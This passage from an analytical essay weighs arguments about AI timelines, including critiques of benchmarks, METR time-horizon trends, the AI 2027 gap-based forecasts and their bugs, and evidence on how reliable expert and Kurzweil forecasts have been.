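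The third assumption Mitchell discusses comes from the words researchers use. They describe programs as "learning" or "understanding", and name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When a program beats the human score on a "reading comprehension" test, newspapers report that computers read better than people, although the program may have found statistical shortcuts that work only on that test. The last assumption is that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so a computer with enough processing power and the right software would have it too. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human concepts depend on having a body, emotions and a social life.

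All four fallacies in Mitchell's 2021 paper affect how a forecaster should read today's results, and her warning that a test's name can overstate what it measures is as useful now as it was then. Her examples have a mixed record. She listed carrying on a conversation among the things that had "turned out to be the hardest challenges for machines", and conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected. ChatGPT appeared about eighteen months later. Transformers, which she described as showing preliminary promise, led to the next large advance. She also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, but the hype had not faded by January 2026, when Rodney Brooks called the current wave the craziest he had seen in fifty years.

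Mitchell's argument supports uncertainty more than it supports long timelines. If researchers have no good way to measure how far they are from human-level AI, they may be closer than they think as well as further away. She would presumably reply that most past errors have been too optimistic. That is a fair reason to discount confident predictions of early success, but it doesn't show how many decades human-level AI will take. Brooks illustrated the difficulty of measuring progress in 2018, when he put the field at less than 1 percent of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, then admitted that he had made the percentage up.

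### Critics who expect a different design to succeed

Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data would produce real understanding, or whether "something more fundamental is missing". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field, written by a panel of 24 that included Brooks. The association asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 percent of those who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

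Of the survey's 475 respondents, about two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 percent in corporate research. Fifty-three percent were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that topic. The survey took place between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, before most of today's leading reasoning models and agents came out, and its respondents might answer differently now.

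The wording matters even more. The question was about scaling up current approaches, which include more than LLMs, and not about improving them in other ways. It also wasn't about when AGI would arrive, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to produce AGI within ten years. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses of current systems from the report, including poor long-term planning, the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for events. These are all objections to one family of designs, and researchers are working on remedies. About 62 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person. The chapter on embodied AI lists many unsolved problems but reports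 "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines that match human performance in the physical world.

Several well-known critics of LLMs combine these views. LeCun considers LLMs a dead end on the way to human-level AI, partly because he thinks errors accumulate as they generate text. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop world models, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. Brooks thinks that is a reasonable aim, but complains that everyone who talks about world models means something different. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that LLMs learn to imitate what people write and have no goals in the world that they could use to check what they have learned. He favours systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions.

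Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, differs most from Brooks about what today's failures imply for later AI. In *Foom & Doom*, a pair of essays from June 2025, Byrnes argued that LLMs will not lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) but that a later design will. He expects this design to learn somewhat as the brain does, need relatively little computing power, and improve very quickly once researchers have found the central idea. He thinks the failures of LLMs are almost no evidence that powerful AI is far away, though they are good evidence about LLMs themselves.

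Byrnes and Brooks therefore disagree mainly about how long a replacement would take. Brooks relies on his first time scale. Byrnes rejects it for the case that matters most, because he thinks a design could look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds. Neither has much evidence, since Brooks generalises from technologies mostly unlike AI and Byrnes describes an algorithm that nobody has found.

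### Whether AI shortens the first time scale

The main reply to Brooks is that AI now does part of the research, so the next idea may mature faster than earlier ones. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that "we are not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs". In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

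That is a very large change in six months, but it does not translate directly into years saved. Suppose a new idea would normally need fifteen years of research, and AI did 26 percent of that work instantly. The remaining 74 percent would still take about eleven years. To reduce fifteen years to three, AI would have to eliminate 80 percent of the time. The share may keep rising, and this calculation leaves out AI's ability to try many ideas at once. But a company's research mostly improves the design it already sells, and the figure does not separate leading a project to make LLMs better from finding what should replace them.

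The history of neural networks is mixed evidence about what faster research could achieve. Part of the delay was intellectual, since years passed between Rosenblatt's idea of backpropagation and a working method. But Mitchell attributes the success of deep learning around 2010 to huge datasets from the web and fast parallel chips, as well as to better training methods. Researchers in 1975 could not have trained a modern network however clever they were. Chips and data are now plentiful for software that learns from text or images, so a shortage of either may not delay the next advance there. Robots also need better hands, motors and records of physical contact, and people have to build and test these in the physical world, which limits how fast the work can go.

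Brooks has answered a version of this reply. When a reader of his August 2026 essay suggested that generative AI was compressing the cycles, perhaps to ten years instead of twenty to fifty, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. He wrote that everyone in his examples had made it too, and that the only reason to believe it was the wish to be living at a special moment. He had given some of the examples the year before. In 2011 IBM expected its program Watson, which had just won the quiz show Jeopardy!, to be assisting doctors in as little as eighteen months. In 2016 the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would be better than them within five years. Brooks observed in 2025 that hospitals needed more radiologists than ever.

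These cases are a good reason to start from a low probability when somebody announces that progress has changed speed, but not to ignore evidence that it has. Brooks accepts that computer chips were different. He explains that they improved exponentially for decades because early chips used electrical currents far larger than they needed to tell a 1 from a 0, so engineers could halve the currents many times before they came near a physical limit. He rejects the same forecast for humanoid robots because their motors are already close to such limits. By this standard, the claim that AI speeds up AI research should be judged by its mechanism, which his answer to the reader does not examine. IBM and Hinton were predicting what AI would do in medicine, not claiming that AI had begun to do the research that produces better AI.

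Brooks's forecast for 2036 offers one way to decide between the two sides. If a design that is not based on the neurons of 1960 is clearly leading the field by, say, 2031, his first time scale is too long, at least for software. If no such design has appeared by 2036, that will be weaker evidence in his favour, because LLMs may have improved so much that nobody needed a replacement. A better measure would be the time from the first paper on an idea to a repeatable demonstration, for ideas first published after 2025. If this regularly took three or four years, and AI had done much of the work in between, the lack of a laboratory demonstration would no longer be a good reason to predict a date decades away. Higher scores from the current design, or a larger share of research led by AI, would not settle the question. For robots, the parcel delivery that Brooks described in 2018 would test his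 third law. A robot that went from its first solid demonstration to 99.99 percent reliability in five years would have taken a quarter of the time he allows.

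## The view that present gaps can be turned into time estimates

When an objection names an ability that AI or robots lack, some forecasters try to estimate how long researchers will need to supply it, and so arrive at a date. If several abilities are missing, they estimate each one and combine the results. Erdil, by contrast, largely sets today's limits aside, and Brooks expects many of them to last for decades.

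### One missing ability

Dwarkesh Patel argued this way in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He found that LLMs lacked continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools to help produce his podcast. The models tidied transcripts, picked out clips and drafted essays with him, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and his audience liked. A model could pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended.

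Patel doubted that better instructions would solve this. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play that way, however good the notes became.

He was doubtful about the next few years but optimistic about the next few decades. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that can't build up context can't replace employees. But he expected researchers to solve the problem eventually, and copies of one model could then pool what they learned in every job.

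Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week, and even odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Both dates rest on analogies. He thought AI's ability to use a computer was at the stage its language ability had reached with GPT-2, and GPT-4 had followed GPT-2 by four years. He saw no obvious way to make AI learn on the job, but seven years seemed long enough to find one, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. Brooks takes backpropagation as the precedent, which would give a much later date. Patel also thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall sharply after 2030, when developers could no longer keep increasing training computation more than fourfold a year. If he is right and AI still can't learn on the job by 2032, that ability could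 take much longer to arrive.

Patel returned to the argument in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), which describes companies that train models to use particular software, such as web browsers and Excel. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But the training need not be pointless, because a company that expected a better method in five years might still pay for training that earns money now. He predicted that AI companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026 and that a human-level version might take another five to ten years, which is consistent with his earlier date.

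Two replies to the June essay show how much room such an estimate leaves for disagreement. A co-writer of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within a few years, accepted that the gap was real but gave even odds of closing it by the end of 2028, as he expected AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned the diagnosis. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Current models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree and thought both were shrinking. Differences of degree are easier to forecast than a missing ability because forecasters can extend a trend.

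The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy arrived at a similar timescale in another conversation with Patel. Karpathy uses "agent" to mean something a company could use like an employee or an intern, as Willison explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy considered what today's agents lack for that role and expected those gaps to take about a decade to close.

### Ten abilities in one score

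Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure all the gaps together in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of cognitive testing. They leave out physical skills and divide cognition into ten components worth 10 points each, so 100 points means AGI.

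| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
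| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5, but researchers still use these scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for a frontier model from the same table.

The component scores don't support a date extrapolated from the total. The total rose 30 points in about two and a half years, or roughly twelve a year, and at that pace the last 43 points would take until early 2029. But storage, retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of those 43 points, did not improve at all between the two models, so a straight line through any of their scores never reaches 10. The total rose because other components improved, and some of those now have little or no room left.

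The zero for storing memories corresponds closely to Patel's objection, but it lowers a model's average by only 10 points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice matters because a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. The simple average is therefore useful for summarizing what was missing in 2025, but it is a poor measure of the time left, because a point in memory may take far longer to gain than a point in mathematics.

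### Measuring ability by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a scale with no fixed maximum. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long the task takes a skilled person. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* begins with professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom METR pays to attempt tasks from those fields. It averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

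P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, *h* was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

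*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, the length would grow from 40 hours to a work month of 160 hours after two doublings, or about seven months, and to a work year of 2,000 hours after 5.6 doublings, in the summer of 2028.

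The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. At a 3.6-month doubling time, an error of that size would move a projected date by only about four months.

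Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Data on very long tasks are also limited. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and in May it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite added longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

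A long horizon doesn't mean AI can do a job of the same length. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project beforehand. Its standard tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

The AI 2027 forecasters tried to estimate the gap between such tests and real work piece by piece. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". The company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Forecasters at FutureSearch made separate estimates.

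The forecasters began with RE-Bench, a benchmark they expected AI to saturate soon. It has seven realistic AI research tasks with automatic scores, and they used five. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person could average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past high scores, assumed that it would level off at around 2.0, and found that it would cross 1.5 during 2026. Lifland's own range was September 2025 to January 2031.

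Next they listed what such a system would still lack. For each gap, they described a milestone harder than the previous one and estimated how many months it would take to get from one to the other at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their medians, with 80 percent intervals in brackets.

| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 [2–144] | 16 [1–125] | 12.7 [1.7–48] |
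| Large codebases | 3 [0.5–18] | 3 [0.5–18] | 11 [2.4–33.9] |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 [0.8–45] | 3 [0.5–18] | 18.3 [1.7–58] |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 [0.5–4] | 1.2 [0.5–3] | 2 [0.7–5.3] |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 [0.5–6] | 0.4 [0.1–2] | 2.4 [0.5–4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 [1–48] | 6 [1–36] | 13.5 [4.5–36] |
| Anything else | 5.5 [1–30] | 3 [0.5–18] | 14.7 [2–58.8] |
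| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums in the last row understate the typical total because the estimates are skewed toward longer times. The forecasters simulated the first gap separately and used lognormal distributions for the rest. In these distributions, a gap is as likely to take more than four times the median as less than a quarter of it, and the long outcomes pull the mean above the median. For example, Lifland's median for working with vague goals is 6 months, while the mean is about 21.

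The forecasters therefore combined the gaps by simulation, drawing a length for every gap in each run and adding up the lengths. The draws had a correlation of 0.7, so a run with one hard gap usually had others. Without the correlation, long and short gaps would partly cancel out and the range of totals would be too narrow. The simulation then converted the totals from months at the 2024 pace of progress into calendar time. In the simulation, progress sped up as AI helped with research, and by the end algorithms were improving several times faster than in 2024 (8.5 times in Lifland's median estimate). From about 2028, slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers worked against this speedup.

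Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was December 2028, with an 80 percent interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic's median was 2027 and FutureSearch's was 2032. The three forecasts share a method and a list of gaps, so the differences come from judgements about the size of each gap. For example, FutureSearch allowed 18 months to close the gap on vague goals, while Jurkovic allowed three. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

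### Criticism of the curves

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method, which was to extend METR's trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Critics objected most to the shape of that curve. In the April 2025 version, Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then even infinitely many doublings take only:

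4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

A curve that starts in March 2025 therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028, wherever it starts.

The accelerating curve makes the forecast oddly insensitive to how capable the system has to be. Lifland's median requirement was a horizon of ten work-years at 80 percent reliability. The best public model at the time managed 15 minutes, so the horizon had to double about 16.3 times. That takes 73 months at a constant pace and 37 months on the accelerating curve. If the requirement were 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, the constant pace would give 104 months, but the accelerating curve would give 41, a delay of only four months for a target 120 times as long. A sceptic who persuaded Lifland that the real job was far harder than the test would therefore hardly have changed that part of the forecast.

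In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that acceleration was less likely at the start and became more likely as horizons grew. He also allowed for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from December 2028 to March 2030 using the gaps method, and from August 2027 to February 2029 using the trend. In December 2025 the forecasters reported a bug that had made their median about nine months too early. At the halfway point of one example, the code would have multiplied the speed of progress by 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87.

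The forecasters conceded other points to a critic who had gone through the code. They agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path, and that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the method. They also accepted that the maximum RE-Bench score was a guess, but thought a guess was better than fitting no curve. That is a fair defence of the first step, since moving the assumed maximum by 0.25 shifts saturation by only about half a year, but the gaps that follow are larger and less certain.

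The forecasters published a new model at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 it combined three ways of estimating when AI would automate coding, and each forecaster chose how to weight them. Its dates applied only if companies went as fast as they technically could. At that point the forecasters judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. More recent evidence points to a faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November METR report on Anthropic, which estimates that capabilities there have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of AI 2027, whose forecasters had assumed that algorithms would be improving only 5 to 60 percent faster when AI saturated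 RE-Bench. The two measures differ, but the acceleration the forecasters were criticised for assuming seems to have begun.

### Gaps that nobody listed

The method's main weakness is that forecasters can list only the gaps they have noticed. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, and people discovered what else a machine needed only after computers had mastered the game. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for unnoticed gaps with the last item in their list, "anything else". It makes up 13 percent of Lifland's summed medians, 9 percent of Jurkovic's and 20 percent of FutureSearch's. The data don't determine those shares. If the unnoticed gaps took as long to close as all the named ones together, Lifland's sum would rise from 42.5 months to 74.

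The gap that stood out most in 2026 was between tasks with checkable answers and more open-ended work. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to its abilities. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) found a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, substantially better at tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of them useful. Faisal adds that one model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every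 model a year earlier was clearly below it. The gap is therefore narrowing, but there are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast.

The difference between tests and ordinary work may also be larger than a list of gaps suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent reliability, the time horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the forecast in the original AI 2027 scenario was over a hundred times too high.

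Lifland had expected such a difference. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on real work, but he set the requirement on METR's tasks at ten years, twenty times as long, partly to allow for what the tests leave out. His allowance was not far below the ratios Naam found for METR's chart. Naam also found that the discrepancy with forecasts had roughly tripled since June. If it keeps growing, any fixed allowance will eventually be too small.

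Adding up gaps can also produce dates that are too late, because one advance may close several gaps. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 on seven of Hendrycks's ten components, and the seven improvements probably did not each need a separate breakthrough. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to avoid double counting by estimating only the extra difficulty of each milestone, which is why they gave less than two months to handling several connected projects. But they could not account for an advance they had not thought of. An AI that learned on the job as Patel describes might master a company's codebase, its special skills and its unstated goals in the same few weeks. Unnoticed gaps have the opposite effect, making estimates too early, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

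### The same objection at three years and at thirty

All these forecasts cover the next few years or the next decade, when today's family of designs may well still lead. Over longer periods, a forecaster also has to consider what the objection implies about later designs. A simple calculation, with all its numbers invented for illustration, separates the two.

Let *s* be the chance that today's design still leads after a given number of years. The chance that AI can do some task by then is:

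P(success) = *s* × P(success if today's design still leads) + (1 − *s*) × P(success if it has been replaced)

Suppose the chance that today's design still leads after a given number of years is *s* = exp(−years/15), which means that replacement is equally likely in every year until it happens and takes fifteen years on average. Before any objection, the chance of success is 0.6 if today's design still leads and 0.5 if another has replaced it. A convincing objection to today's design cuts the 0.6 to 0.1. The 0.5 stays the same if the objection applies only to that design, but falls to 0.3 if it also reveals a problem that later designs will probably share.

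| Years ahead | *s* | No objection | Objection to today's design only | Objection carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

At three years, the objection lowers the forecast mainly through its effect on today's design. That effect takes the forecast from 0.58 to 0.17, and applying the objection to later designs as well removes only another 0.03. At thirty years, the objection lowers the forecast from 0.51 to 0.45 if it applies only to today's design, and to 0.27 if it also applies to later ones. With these numbers, whether the objection applies to later designs matters more than its effect on today's design after about nineteen years.

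The result depends on how quickly designs change. If replacement took forty years on average instead of fifteen, an objection that applies only to today's design would still cut the thirty-year forecast from 0.55 to 0.31. The example also leaves out extensions, such as the step from plain LLMs to reasoning models, which may remove a limit without replacing the design.

Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about continual learning. Patel's objection, that there is no obvious way to fit it into models like today's LLMs, mostly affects the first of the two conditional chances, so he could be doubtful about the next few years and confident about the next few decades. Greenblatt's diagnosis made the problem sound smaller, but any system that learns on the job has to judge its own work and learn from few examples. If either ability proved hard to improve, his diagnosis would lower a thirty-year forecast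 more than Patel's would.

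## The view that nobody can see decades ahead

Patel, Brooks and Lifland reach very different dates, but all three treat an ability that AI lacks as evidence of how long researchers will take to develop it. Other sceptics doubt that anyone can judge this well, because nobody has made many forecasts of this kind, seen the results and learned from them. In their view, this applies equally to a critic who expects robots to stay clumsy until 2060 and an enthusiast who expects human-level AI in 2030.

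### Judgement without feedback

Armstrong and colleagues draw on research by James Shanteau, whose main finding is that how well experts judge depends more on the nature of the task than on the expert. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and analyse it objectively, and when they quickly learn whether they were right. They do badly when the task is unique, when the thing they are judging keeps changing, and when feedback comes late or never.

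Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost every feature that makes experts unreliable. Its one clear advantage is that people expect some errors. One of the problems is slow feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in 2040, or that it would not arrive before then, is still waiting for a result.

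As a partial remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that experts divide the problem into pieces and let a simple model combine them, because experts are often better at designing such a model than at making the prediction themselves. By that reasoning, Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps should be better than a single guess, although they still have to guess the length of each gap. Brooks gets some feedback by scoring his predictions every year, but so far mostly on events less than ten years after he made them.

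### Ninety-five dated predictions

Much of the evidence on AI forecasts comes from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It contains 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 give a date for its arrival. Armstrong and colleagues left out dates after 2100 and found a standard deviation of 26 years, with no sign that the predictions were converging. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates were still to come. Over a third put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The data did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

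Armstrong and colleagues also reported standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, which suggested that expertise made no difference. That comparison is mistaken because the database never recorded who was an expert, as *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains. The column that Armstrong and Sotala apparently used in the earlier paper behind this result recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible answers. An expert who gave a model or an argument would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error.

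Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, though each contains few predictions. The table can't show which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so their optimism could be a cause of their expertise rather than a result.

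The preference for predictions of 15 to 25 years remains after the correction and is better evidence of a problem. Someone who always says "in twenty years" will name 1980 in 1960 and 2030 in 2010. If human-level AI does arrive around 2030, the second prediction will be correct but no more informative about AI than the first. The same is true of a sceptic who always says "not for decades" and is right for most of a century.

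### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is unusual in having published enough dated forecasts for others to score. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues divided the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

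The volunteers made 531 assessments. They judged the statement true in 27 percent of them, weakly true in 15 percent, weakly false in 14 percent and false in 32 percent, and could not classify the rest. The often-quoted success rate of 42 percent is therefore a share of assessments, not of the 172 statements. One volunteer assessed every statement, supplying almost a third of the total, but weighting the volunteers equally changed the results by only about one percentage point. A separate group, which worked without blinding or random order, was harsher and found 57 percent false or weakly false.

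Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 percent impressive because many of the statements were specific. That is reasonable, but nobody else in 1999 made forecasts on the same 172 points, so we can't tell how well another informed forecaster would have done.

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements from the same book. They judged about half false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. All of them rejected the same five statements, including forecasts of three-dimensional images in ordinary phone calls and of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Two other forecasts, that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote, were false in 2019 but seem to have come true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person.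 So Kurzweil could be right about a capability and still misjudge when people would use it.

Kurzweil also rated himself far more highly than the volunteers did. Reviews he commissioned of his forecasts for 2009 gave him 102 out of 108 (94 percent) on one count and 127 out of 147 (86 percent) on another. A forecaster who marks failures as successes learns little from feedback. Brooks also marks his own predictions, although a prediction such as "no earlier than 2028" is harder to mark generously. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his own judgement.

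### Effort and insight

Some technical problems take a more predictable amount of time to solve than others. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", work and resources that people can be confident will solve a problem, from "insight", new and unexpected ideas. Managers can often estimate well how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is an extreme case of grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly predictable rate. Nobody can predict when an insight will come in this way, and most problems need both grind and insight.

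The distinction helps in interpreting technical objections. If robots lack a useful sense of touch because companies have not made enough sensors and recordings, a forecaster can estimate the cost and the time. But if nobody knows how a robot should learn from such recordings, the date depends on when somebody has the idea. Patel's objection is partly of the second kind, since he saw no obvious way to add continual learning to today's models.

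Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to show how hard insight is to predict. They asked how anyone would predict when mathematicians would settle it. They wrote that if building human-level AI were similarly difficult, forecasts of its date would be much less reliable.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein,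 2026) reports computer checks that also confirmed it.

How surprising was that date? A forecaster in 2014 who knew only the age of the problem could have used a simple rule. If a problem has been open for *T* years, and there is nothing special about the moment when someone asks, the chance that it stays open for another *t* years is:

P(still open) = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

In 2014 the hypothesis had been open for 155 years, so under the rule, the chance that it would still be open twelve years later was 155/167, or 93 percent. That left a 7 percent chance of a proof by 2026, and even odds of one by 2169. The proof came early by this standard, which supports the claim that nobody in 2014 could have worked out the date.

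If nobody can predict when an insight will come, it could come next year. This counts against the common argument that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new insight. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for more than a century and a half, and this was little help in predicting when it would be solved.

The proof also suggests that the boundary between effort and insight can move. If AI can produce and test mathematical ideas, more computing power can do some of what once depended on inspiration, and growth in computing power is easier to forecast than inspiration. One proof can't show how far this extends. Lean can check every step of a proof, but testing a new learning method may require an expensive training run, and testing a new robot hand requires physical trials. People also contributed to the proof. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced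 me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Armstrong and colleagues supposed only for the sake of argument that building human-level AI might be as hard as proving the hypothesis, so the proof is no evidence that human-level AI is close.

### Probabilities without a track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor apply a similar scepticism to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, not to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In their view, a forecaster can justify such an estimate to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own record.

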